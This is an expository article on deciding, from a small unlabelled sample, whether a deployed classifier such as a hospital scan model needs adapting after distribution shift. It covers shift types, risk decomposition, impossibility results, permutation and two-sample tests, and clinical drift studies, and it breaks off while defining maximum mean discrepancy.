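# Testing whether a deployed classifier needs adapting to a new environment, from a small sample

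## The decision and the ideas it rests on

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest scan "diseased" or "healthy", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Its developers train it on examples whose labels they know, then measure its accuracy on other examples from the same place. That measurement holds for later use only if later inputs come from the same distribution, and often they do not. A second hospital might have a different scanner and older patients, and pneumonia is more common in winter than in summer. Such a difference is called distribution shift, and it can reduce a classifier's accuracy a lot, a little, or not at all.

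One body of research develops tests that detect a shift in the data, and another, domain adaptation, develops ways to refit a model to new data, often without new labels. Someone with a working classifier and a few inputs from a new environment needs parts of both, but first needs to know whether to adapt the classifier.

### Four options and a worked case

The source is the environment where the makers trained and validated the classifier, together with its data distribution. The target is the new environment. Labelled source data are plentiful and include a reference sample held out from training. The only target data are a small target sample, mostly unlabelled because labelling takes expert time or labels arrive late. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) designed a test for this setting that is meant to work with as few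 as ten target inputs.

The user can leave the classifier alone, collect labels for part of the target sample, adapt the classifier (anything from moving a threshold to retraining it), or withdraw it and let people do the work. All four options have drawbacks. Collecting labels takes radiologists' time, and withdrawing the classifier takes much more.

Suppose hospital A has a classifier that looks for a disease in scans. The disease shows in 20% of A's scans. The classifier misses 30% of diseased scans and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, so its error at A is 10%. Hospital B wants to use the classifier and supplies 50 unlabelled scans. Its radiologists have time to label 20 of them. The disease shows in 60% of B's scans, but in the standard version of the case, B's staff do not know this. Diseased scans look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones.

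| Per 100 scans | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 20 | 60 |
| Diseased but missed | 6 | 18 |
| Healthy but wrongly flagged | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 10 | 20 |
| Total flagged | 18 | 44 |

A risk is the expected value of a loss. The error rate is the simplest example, with a loss of 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. A hospital might prefer to give a missed disease a larger loss than a false flag, which would change the risk. The tolerance is the rise in risk that the user will accept before acting, and the user has to set it in advance. At B it is 5 percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if the target risk exceeds the source risk by more than the tolerance, and benign otherwise. A shift that lowers the risk is therefore benign too. B's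 error of 20% is above the limit of 15%, so the shift there is harmful, though nobody at B can see this directly from 50 unlabelled scans.

### Kinds of shift

X is the input and Y is its label. The source and target each have a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. This distribution equals P(X) times P(Y|X), where P(Y|X) is the chance of each label given the input. It also equals P(Y) times P(X|Y), where P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class. The usual kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

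Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. This would happen if B saw more elderly patients but a scan of a given appearance carried the same chance of disease as before. Under label shift, which is B's situation, the class frequencies P(Y) change and P(X|Y) stays the same. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now tends to have a different label. This would happen if B's doctors used a stricter definition of the disease.

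The same observation can fit more than one kind of shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model trained on X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% had the illness. In January, the model suddenly flags 5% of patients. If this is label shift, there is an outbreak, and the true rate may well be above 5%, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to underestimate it. If it is covariate shift, the clinic is seeing a different mix of X-rays, but the probability of pneumonia given any particular X-ray is unchanged.

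The definitions also overlap. At A, 14 of every 18 flagged scans (78%) are truly diseased, compared with 42 of every 44 (95%) at B. Among unflagged scans, the diseased share rises from 7% at A to 32% at B. A label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, so a method that assumes covariate shift makes a false assumption at B. Strictly, B also has a concept shift, but by convention the shift is called a label shift when class frequencies account for the whole change.

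Lipton and colleagues argue that correcting a model is impossible without some assumption about what source and target have in common. They consider label shift a reasonable assumption for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms and an outbreak can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms. Podkopaev and Ramdas reply that such assumptions are unverifiable and often unrealistic, because mutations and partly effective drugs can change the symptoms while the prevalence is also changing.

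Evidence from real hospitals supports those who doubt that label shift is ever pure, so the example of hospital B is a simplification. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. Class frequencies differed greatly, with pneumonia appearing in 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. But a neural network also correctly identified the hospital system from the image for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs. If the systems had differed only in how common each disease was, healthy chests would have looked the same at each, and no network could have identified the system so accurately.

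### Change, harm and remedy

Three questions bear on the choice among the four options: whether the data have changed, whether the risk has risen by more than the tolerance, and whether a given adaptation would lower the risk. These questions can have different answers, but they are easy to confuse, as when someone orders retraining because a monitoring system reports drift.

Some shifts do no harm. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) split photographs of objects by viewing angle, with views from one half of the circle in the source and views from the other half in the target. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. Similarly, if disease at Hospital B had risen only to 30%, the error would be 12.5%, which is within the tolerance. A detector that measures only the size of a shift cannot distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones.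 *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on foundation models for tabular data, acknowledges this limit in its own detector and proposes requiring a second signal, an estimate of the harm itself, before declaring a shift harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue against raising alarms for benign shifts at all, because needless alarms delay deployment and make it more expensive.

The classifier's error can also rise when the scans themselves look the same. If B's doctors applied a stricter definition of disease to scans just like A's, a comparison of unlabelled scans would find no difference, but the error could still double.

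A rise in risk also does not show that a particular adaptation would reduce it. Many classifiers compute a score for each scan and flag scans that score above a cut-off. One simple adaptation, recentring, shifts the cut-off by the change in the average score. At B the average is higher because more scans are diseased, so recentring raises the cut-off and the classifier misses even more disease. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, recentring raises the share of diseased scans missed from 30% to 63%, and the error from 20% to 38%. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) proves that, for a model of this type with classes equally common at the source, recentring raises the risk under every pure label shift.

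They also construct two target environments with exactly the same input distribution. In one, the original classifier errs on 56% of inputs and the adapted one on 25%. In the other, the original errs on 21% and the adapted one on 53%. Since the two environments differ only in their labels, the user cannot tell which one they are in from unlabelled inputs, however many they collect.

An adaptation may lower the risk even when the new environment has not raised it. If disease prevalence at B falls to 5%, the classifier's error drops to 6.25%, well below its error at A, but a rule that never flags anything would err on only 5% of scans. No hospital would want that rule, which is a reason to choose the loss carefully before asking whether an adaptation helps.

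### How a hypothesis test works

All three questions concern whole distributions, but the user has only samples. Two samples from the same distribution will differ somewhat by chance. A hypothesis test is a procedure for deciding whether an observed difference is larger than chance would readily produce.

It starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the test holds to be true until the data tell strongly enough against it. For the question of change, the null hypothesis is that source and target inputs have the same distribution, and a test of it is a two-sample test. For the question of harm, Podkopaev and Ramdas take as null hypothesis that the target risk is at most the source risk plus the tolerance:

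R(target) ≤ R(source) + tolerance.

The null hypothesis of no harm is one-sided, since only a rise in risk counts against it. Rejecting the null hypothesis of no change does not mean rejecting this one.

Next the user picks a test statistic, a number that tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions are true. The test rejects the null hypothesis, or "raises the alarm", when the p-value is at or below the significance level, commonly 0.05. This level is the highest probability that the test allows of a false alarm, which is an alarm raised when the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the user sets the level beforehand, whereas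 the p-value is computed from the data. They also warn that a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, which is the most common misreading, because the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true.

For small samples the most useful way to get a p-value is the permutation test. Suppose the classifier flags 22 of B's 50 scans and 9 of 50 scans from A's reference sample, a gap of 13. If the two hospitals' scans come from one distribution, it is arbitrary which scans carry the name A and which carry B. So the user pools the 100 scans, deals them at random into two piles of 50, notes the gap in flags between the piles, and repeats this 999 times. Luck alone yields a gap of 13 or more, in either direction, in about 9 of the 999 shuffles. The p-value, in the form that *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025)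 gives, is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or exceed the observed statistic) / (1 + number of shuffles),

here 10/1000, or 0.01. The user rejects the hypothesis of no change. Random shuffles stand in for the full set of orderings, which for 100 scans is a number of 158 digits. The added 1 counts the arrangement that actually occurred, and with it the false alarm probability stays at or below the chosen level, as *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves. The guarantee needs no bell curves and no minimum sample size, and it holds for any statistic.

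The test does need exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis every ordering of the pooled scans must be equally likely. Repeated scans of one patient can break this. The NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used holds 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients, an average of between three and four each. If hospital B's 50 scans came from a dozen people, a small p-value might reflect those particular patients rather than a lasting difference between the hospitals. Taking one scan per patient avoids the problem but leaves a smaller sample.

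### When a test finds nothing

The significance level limits false alarms. Missed alarms depend on the test's power, which is the probability that it raises the alarm when there is a change to detect. If A has enough data for us to know its flag rate almost exactly, at 18%, then a one-sided test at the 5% level with 50 scans from B raises the alarm at 15 or more flags. At B's true flag rate of 44%, its power is 98%. With 10 scans, the test needs at least 5 flags and its power is 47%, so it misses a tripling of disease more than half the time.

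That shift is large, and the statistic is well suited to it. Across a range of simulated shifts in small images, the best method that Rabanser and colleagues tried had a detection rate of 19% with 10 target inputs and 47% with 50. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also found that more inputs generally help with aerial and satellite images, but the same detector's behavior varied with the model and the shift.

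A test that fails to reject the null hypothesis has not confirmed it. Greenland and colleagues write that even large effects may be "drowned in noise" in a small study. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting change points, proves that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single data set, and that "non-rejection carries no positive content". Treating non-rejection as confirmation is still a common mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In research on Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect". Only 13% did so when they saw a confidence interval instead, which is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

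The pneumonia study contains a good example. Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased scan above a random healthy one. Their NIH-trained model scored 0.750 on new NIH scans and 0.695 at Mount Sinai, a significant drop. At Indiana it scored 0.725, with a p-value of 0.58, which they called "equivalent performance" in the abstract. But Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.644 to 0.807. That range includes both 0.750 and 0.695, so the Indiana data are compatible with no loss and with a loss at least as large as the one at Mount Sinai.

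A hospital that wants evidence of safety can reverse the hypotheses, making the null hypothesis that the risk has risen by more than 5 points. The hospital then needs data that reject this hypothesis before it accepts the classifier as safe, so a sample too small to reject it counts against using the classifier.

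## When a shift lowers accuracy, and what unlabelled inputs can show of it

How much a shift changes the risk depends on how far the data have moved and where the classifier makes mistakes. An unlabelled target sample provides information about the movement. Information about the mistakes comes from the labelled source data, and it applies to the target only if something about the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same.

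### The change in risk, kind by kind

Let e(x) be the local error rate, the share of wrong answers among inputs of type x. The risk is the average of e(x), with each type of input weighted by its frequency. Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) alone, and nobody has touched the classifier, so e(x) stays the same and only the frequencies change:

R(target) − R(source) = Σ e(x) × [P_target(x) − P_source(x)], summed over all inputs x.

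Suppose 80% of hospital A's scans come from a new scanner, on which the classifier errs 5% of the time, and 20% come from an old one, on which it errs 30% of the time. The classifier's overall error at A is then 10%. At a second hospital with the same two machines, 40% of scans come from the old one, so the error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, the most that a 5-point tolerance allows. A third hospital has scrapped its old scanner, so its error is 5%. The share of scans from the old scanner differs from A's by 20 points at both hospitals, so any statistic that measures only the distance from A's mix of scanners has the same value at both.

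If a covariate shift moves a share d of the inputs, the risk changes by at most d times the gap between the highest and lowest local error rates. Here that limit is 0.2 × 25 = 5 points. The gap cannot exceed 100 points, so a covariate shift that moves 5% of the inputs or fewer always stays within a 5-point tolerance. This is not much help with 50 scans, because the sample is too small to establish that so few inputs have moved. The typical chance error in B's flag rate alone is 7 points.

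*When to Trust a PFN* covers the special case where every input has one correct label. Each e(x) is then 0 or 1, and the change in accuracy depends only on how much of the data moves into or out of the region where the model makes errors. Models make errors in different regions, so the same shift can lower their accuracy by different amounts. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, three image classifiers all lost accuracy on new collections of images, and the loss varied with both the model and the collection.

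Label shift has a formula of the same form, with classes in place of inputs. If e(y) is the error rate within class y, then

R(target) − R(source) = Σ e(y) × [P_target(y) − P_source(y)], summed over the classes y.

The classifier misclassifies 30% of diseased scans and 5% of healthy ones, and disease is 40 percentage points more common at B than at A. Its error therefore rises by 0.4 × (30% − 5%) = 10 points, from 10% at A to 20% at B. The error at a hospital with disease prevalence π is 5% + 25% × π, so a label shift becomes harmful once prevalence passes 40%. A classifier with equal error rates in both classes would have the same overall error whatever the class frequencies.

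Under concept shift the local error rates themselves change. If the inputs keep their frequencies,

R(target) − R(source) = Σ P(x) × [e_target(x) − e_source(x)].

In the extreme case every label flips, perhaps because a hospital's records use 0 for disease where A used 1. The classifier's right answers become wrong and vice versa, so the error goes from 10% to 90% without any change in the scans. In milder cases the error can rise or fall. If a new definition of the disease relabels 10% of the scans, the error could end up anywhere between 0% and 20%, depending on how many of the relabelled scans the classifier used to get right.

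Most real shifts change both the frequencies and the local error rates. The change in risk then splits exactly into a frequency part and a label part:

R(target) − R(source) = Σ e_source(x) × [P_target(x) − P_source(x)] + Σ P_target(x) × [e_target(x) − e_source(x)].

Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the frequency part, as long as the source contains every type of input that occurs in the target. Estimating the label part requires either target labels or an assumption that replaces them, because it contains e_target(x).

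To split the rise in error at Hospital B into its two parts, suppose for simplicity that the only recorded feature of a scan is whether the classifier flags it. At A, 4 of every 18 flagged scans (22%) are errors, as are 6 of every 82 unflagged scans (7%). B flags 44% of its scans. At A's local error rates, this mix would give an error of 0.44 × 22.2% + 0.56 × 7.3% = 13.9%. The frequency part therefore accounts for 3.9 points of the rise, and the label part for the other 6.1. Given the same scans from B and the same records from A, an analyst who assumes covariate shift will report 13.9%, within the limit of 15%, while one who assumes label shift will report 20%, above it.

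### Why more unlabelled inputs do not settle it

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two analysts cannot resolve their disagreement by collecting more scans. The result concerns whether accuracy on the target is identifiable, meaning that perfect knowledge of the available distributions leaves only one possible value for it. The paper considers an analyst who knows the source's joint distribution P(X, Y) and the target's P(X) exactly, as if from infinite samples. Proposition 1 states that, without further assumptions, this analyst can determine accuracy on the target if and only if the same knowledge uniquely determines the target's P(Y|X).

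The "if" part holds because P(X) and P(Y|X) are enough to calculate any classifier's error. For the "only if" part, suppose that two versions of P(Y|X), V and W, both fit everything the analyst knows but differ on some inputs that occur in the target. Suppose also that a classifier answers "healthy" wherever V gives a higher chance of disease than W does, and "diseased" wherever V gives a lower one. This classifier makes more errors under V than under W, so two different error rates are compatible with what the analyst knows.

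The proposition is about methods meant to work for any classifier. For a particular classifier, the two error rates might coincide, and then its accuracy is known even though P(Y|X) is not. A user has no general way to tell from unlabelled inputs that this has occurred. Garg and colleagues also point out that P(Y|X) is exactly what one needs to specify the best possible classifier for the target, so in general estimating accuracy is as hard as finding that classifier.

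They conclude in Corollary 1 that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They include their own estimator in this, which uses the classifier's confidence and does well on many benchmarks.

To illustrate the corollary, Garg and colleagues draw inputs from two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, and change the proportions of the mixture. The new P(X) fits label shift and covariate shift equally well, but the two imply different errors, as at hospital B. For some classifiers the two errors are equal, for example when the source classes are equally common and the cut-off lies midway between the curves. Garg and colleagues state that the errors differ for every classifier, but their derivation has a sign error in its last line. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ,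 such as the one at hospital B.

### What each assumption buys

Any claim about accuracy based on unlabelled target data therefore also needs an assumption. Assumptions differ in how much they let us conclude about accuracy and in whether the data could show they are false. The table assumes that hospital B's flag rate is known to be exactly 44% and, again, that the flag is the only recorded feature.

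| Assumption | Implied error at B | Could B's unlabelled scans refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | There is nothing to refute |
| Covariate shift | 13.9% | No, if A has scans of every type seen at B |
| As above, but the chance of disease given the scan may have changed by up to 5 points on average | 8.9% to 18.9% | No |
| Label shift | 20% | Sometimes |
| 60% of B's scans are diseased, with nothing assumed about the kind of shift | 16% to 96% | No |

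Unlabelled inputs cannot refute covariate shift because any P(X) is compatible with A's P(Y|X). However, an analyst can use them to check a side condition that Garg and colleagues include, that every type of target input also occurs in the source. If B has a scanner of a make that A never owned, A's records contain no local error rate for scans from that make, and the formula for covariate shift lacks a value it needs.

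Label shift is easier to refute, because it implies that B's scans are a mixture of A's diseased scans and A's healthy scans. Since the classifier flags 70% of diseased scans and 5% of healthy ones, the flag rate under label shift must lie between 5% and 70%. If the classifier flagged 90% of a large sample from B, that would refute label shift. Full images provide many more ways to refute it than the flag alone, as Zech and colleagues showed by training a network to recognise hospitals from their images. But a flag rate of 44% is compatible with both label shift and covariate shift, so a rate within the range does not confirm label shift.

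The third row relaxes the covariate shift assumption slightly, which turns the single error estimate into a range. The range still excludes the true error of 20%, because the chance of disease given the flag changed by 22 points on average at B. The analyst could not detect this from the unlabelled scans.

The last row shows how useful one outside fact can be. Suppose B learns from a disease registry that 60% of the patients it scans have the disease. The classifier flags only 44% of scans, so even if every flag is correct, it misses the disease in 16% of scans. Its error is therefore at least 16%, which is above the limit, whatever kind of shift has occurred. A sample of 50 scans leaves too much uncertainty in the flag rate for this to count as proof, but a few thousand scans would be enough.

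### When covariate shift is too weak an assumption

Under covariate shift, the table gives a single figure because the example had only two types of input, flagged and unflagged, and both were common at A. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined what happens when these conditions don't hold. They asked when anyone can learn a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, which is a harder question than how well an existing classifier does.

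In one of their examples, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, and all others have label 1. The classifier predicts 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the 10% of inputs above 0.9. In the target, every input lies above 0.9. The classifier is wrong about all of them if they keep their label of 1, and right about all of them if their label in the target is 0. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target, a standard method of adaptation, removes all the error in the first case but makes the classifier wrong about every target input in the second.

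Here, assuming covariate shift would decide between the cases, because the source has labelled inputs above 0.9. In another of their examples, the assumption doesn't help. The scale is divided into small equal steps. Source inputs fall only on the odd steps and all have label 0, while target inputs fall only on the even steps and all have label 1. No input occurs in both environments, so the assumption that the same input has the same chance of each label in both holds trivially. Any classifier with a single cut-off can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, yet the cut-off that classifies the source perfectly is wrong about nearly all of the target.

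Ben-David and colleagues also prove, in general, that covariate shift is not enough to guarantee a low error on the target, even together with either similar input distributions or the existence of one classifier, within the family considered, that has a low error in both environments. In either case, for any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target inputs satisfies both assumptions but gives the method an error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least one half. The proof uses two opposite labellings of the target that give the learner the same data, so its errors under the two always add up to 100%.

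Similar inputs plus a common low-error classifier do suffice, with or without covariate shift. This follows from an earlier bound that Ben-David and others published in 2006, and the bound bears directly on the question of harm. For every classifier in the family,

|R(target) − R(source)| ≤ distance + λ.

The distance compares how often source and target inputs fall in regions where two classifiers of the family disagree, and unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it. λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. Estimating λ requires labels from the target, so a user may find a tiny distance and still have no bound on the harm, as with the odd and even steps, where λ is close to 1.

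Covariate shift does not include the smoothness assumption that similar inputs tend to have the same label, although two nearly identical hospital scans usually do have the same diagnosis. Ben-David and colleagues argue that the problem is realistic in that the source and target samples are unlikely to share an input when the range of possible inputs is much larger than the samples. No two chest scans are identical, so for images covariate shift has practical consequences only when combined with a rule for which scans count as alike. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total sample size needed for learning grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, so these inputs have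 a provable use.

Many models seem to cope well with data quite unlike their training data, which worst-case bounds do not explain. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, offer a more optimistic theory. They assume that some summary of the inputs preserves what matters for the label and makes source and target alike. The user has a list of candidate summaries but does not know which is right. Suppose the candidates for a scan are the density of a shadow and its shape. If density predicts disease poorly at A, source data alone rule it out. If both predict well at A, but the shadows at B have familiar shapes and densities that never occurred at A, unlabelled scans from B rule out density. If both predict well at A and B's scans resemble A's in both respects, but the two summaries lead to different predictions for B's patients, only labels from B can decide between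 them. A few labels would be enough, since the user is choosing between two candidates, not training a classifier from scratch.

This explains well how unlabelled data can help without contradicting Proposition 1. The data eliminate candidates from a list, but someone has to supply the list and be right that it contains a correct entry. The guarantees that Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove also hold only for large samples, so they don't cover a sample of 50 scans.

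### The price of being safe without labels

A user who cannot determine a classifier's error might prefer one that indicates when a prediction is uncertain. Some classifiers return a prediction set, a list of plausible labels, instead of a single label. For a doubtful scan, the set would be "diseased or healthy". A common requirement is that the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, and a stricter one is that this holds within each class. The stricter requirement matters in medicine because a method can reach 90% overall by doing well on healthy scans while omitting "diseased" from the set for many sick patients.

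Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied what labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs show about such sets. A typical method scores how poorly each scan fits each class, then lists the classes whose scores are below their own thresholds. The right threshold for "diseased" depends on the scores of truly diseased target scans, and unlabelled inputs do not show which scans those are.

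Their Proposition 2 formalizes this using two possible targets with identical inputs. Suppose some of B's scans look typical of the disease and others look odd, with poor scores for "diseased". In one target, the odd scans are all healthy, and a strict threshold for "diseased" is enough. In the other, some of the odd scans are diseased, and the threshold has to be looser. A method without target labels behaves identically in both. To meet the 90% requirement in both, it must list "diseased" for many odd scans, which makes its sets larger than necessary in the target where those scans are healthy. Han and colleagues prove a positive lower bound on this excess for every such method, including those that use randomness.

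A cautious user is slightly better off with prediction sets than with error rates, because a set can always be made valid by listing more labels, whereas the error of an ordinary classifier is unknown. However, a set that lists every label is never wrong but is of no use to a doctor. Han and colleagues note that the result holds for unrestricted shifts and does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift or label shift. If hospital B's shift is purely a label shift, the scores of diseased scans have the same distribution as at A, and A's thresholds remain correct.

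### How often detected shifts do harm

These theorems show that the same unlabelled inputs can occur whether or not a shift is harmful. They do not imply that harm is common, and how often it occurs in practice has to be measured. If nearly every detected shift turned out to be harmful, an alarm from a two-sample test would be good evidence of harm despite Proposition 1.

*When to Trust a PFN* compares detectors on 14 benchmark shifts, from census records to tissue images. In seven of them, accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, the paper's criterion for harm, with losses from 7.4 to 83.5 points. Of the other seven, which count as benign, accuracy fell by less than that in five and rose in two, once by 9.4 points. One of the detectors, D-MMD, is a two-sample test on the inputs. With 128 inputs at a time, it raised an alarm on average in 94% of trials on the harmful shifts and 83% of trials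 on the benign ones. Since half of the shifts were harmful, an alarm raises the probability of harm only from 50% to 53%. D-MMD therefore detects most of these shifts but barely helps to tell the harmful ones from the benign. The 50% is not an estimate of how often shifts are harmful in general, because researchers chose these data sets for a benchmark.

Clinical studies have reached different results. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They tested for shifts between groups of patients, between types of hospital, and over time. They detected no shift from a difference in sex or from an upgrade of the troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. They did detect shifts from differences in age and in where patients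 came from, and from changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests. The shifts they identified came with a loss on at least one of two performance measures for the whole patient population. These results are much worse than the benchmark's, but Subasri and colleagues had picked scenarios they thought might be harmful.

The losses also varied with the patients' age and the direction of the move. When a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUC rose by 0.07 but the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. That second measure depends on how common the outcome is, so part of its fall may reflect a different death rate rather than a worse model. Models moved from academic to community hospitals transferred without trouble so, as with the two scanners, the shift did harm in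 only one direction.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They tracked a classifier for 14 chest conditions across 239,235 X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their detector picked up the first wave after some delay, but the classifier's average AUC hardly changed. The AUC also stayed stable under most of the artificial shifts they created by changing the mix of patients.

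The AUC compares diseased scans with healthy ones, so it does not depend on how many there are of each. At hospital B the AUC is the same as at A, although the error has doubled. A stable AUC during an epidemic is therefore weak evidence that a classifier with a fixed cut-off made no more errors than before. However, Kore and colleagues found that averages of other measures, including precision and recall, were similarly stable under their artificial shifts, which makes the result more convincing. Scores for single diseases moved more than the averages.

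Reports from working systems are less informative because they rarely include accuracy. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses to predict who will need hospital care. In mid-2023 its monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test, and Clalit reran the model with and without a correction. The shift apparently made little difference, since the paper comments that a shift in a more important feature could have affected the final score. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial X-ray tools on past scans at two British hospital trusts and found few signs of drift. Some of them work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. They did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so the study cannot show whether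 the drift they found did any harm, or whether harm occurred without drift. As a partial substitute, they recorded how often human readers accepted the tools' findings. At one site acceptance rose over three months, which they interpret as a sign of growing over-reliance on the tool. If they are right, acceptance can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls.

Nobody has yet measured the share of shifts detected in ordinary use that turn out to be harmful, which is the figure hospital B would want. Measuring it would require collecting labels after each of a series of consecutive alarms, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. The figure would also depend on the sample size. Kore and colleagues found that with 500 X-rays their detector never came close to significance for a change in the proportion of men, and that with 4,000 it needed an increase of 40%. A sample of 50 will miss most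 shifts of that sort. The shifts it does catch will tend to be large, and large shifts can do more harm, so an alarm from a small sample may be more worrying than the same alarm from a big one. This is a guess from the formulas that no study has tested. Kore and colleagues recommend collecting labels and re-evaluating the model after an alarm, which seems better than retraining at once, given how widely the measured harm varies.

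## Testing whether the inputs have changed

Unlabelled inputs rarely show whether a shift is harmful, but a two-sample test can use them to check whether the inputs have changed, without any assumption about the labels. Images are hard to test directly because a scan has hundreds of thousands of pixel values. Many classical tests compare a single number per input, and tests that handle many numbers at once tend to lose power as the count grows. The usual solution is to reduce each input to a few numbers and test those.

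### From scans to a p-value

The user first draws a reference sample from the source. It should come from the held-out data on which the makers measured the classifier's accuracy, because the user wants to know whether that measurement still applies. The reference sample can be much larger than the target sample. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) found that a test gains power from using all the available data, even when the sample sizes are very different. If hospitals A and B each supply 50 scans, the typical chance error in the difference between their flag rates is 8.9 percentage points. If A supplies 2,000, it falls to 7.1 points. More scans from A would then hardly help, since B's 50 scans cause nearly all of the remaining error.

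Next, the user reduces every input in both samples to a short list of numbers, using the same method for both. One method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the combinations of pixels that vary most in the source. Another is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. The user can also take the internal values, called features, of a network trained for some other task, or the outputs of the deployed classifier itself. Each method discards some information, and the test cannot detect a change that affects only what was discarded.

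The user then runs a two-sample test on the reduced data. If the user tests each number separately, they have to correct for multiple testing before comparing the p-values with the significance level.

### Four two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares samples of a single number, such as a classifier's score. Let F(z) be the share of a sample with a value of at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares:

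D = max over z of |F_source(z) − F_target(z)|.

If the scores in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the true gap at hospital B is 29 points. This is slightly more than the 26-point difference in flag rates because the KS test uses the largest gap at any cut-off, not just the one in use. If A's distribution is known almost exactly, a KS test at the 5% level detects a change only when the observed gap is at least about 41 points with 10 scans, or 19 points with 50.

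Reducing each input to K numbers means running K separate KS tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction raises the alarm only if the smallest p-value is at or below α/K, where α is the significance level. This keeps the overall false alarm probability at or below α, even if the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of K events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The correction reduces power somewhat. With ten numbers per input, the required gap rises from 41 to about 52 points with 10 scans, and from 19 to 24 points with 50. A classifier with two classes needs no correction, because its two probabilities add up to 1 and the two tests would be identical.

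For predicted classes, the chi-squared test compares counts. The user makes a table with a row for each sample and a column for each class, and works out the count E that each cell would have if the two samples shared the same class frequencies. With O as the observed count, the statistic is

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E, summed over all cells.

In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 22 of B's 50 scans and 9 of 50 reference scans. The pooled flag rate is 31%, so the expected counts for each sample are 15.5 flagged scans and 34.5 unflagged ones. Every observed count differs from its expected count by 6.5, which gives X² = 7.9 and a p-value of 0.005. The permutation test gave 0.01 for the same counts. The chi-squared p-value is an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. Ten scans with a flag rate of 18% have an expected count of 1.8 flags, so a permutation or exact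 test is safer for a sample that small.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of numbers at once. It uses a kernel κ, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the pooled inputs. With s and s′ for two different source inputs and t and t′ for two different target inputs,

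MMD² = average κ(s, s′) + average κ(t, t′) − 2 × average κ(s, t).

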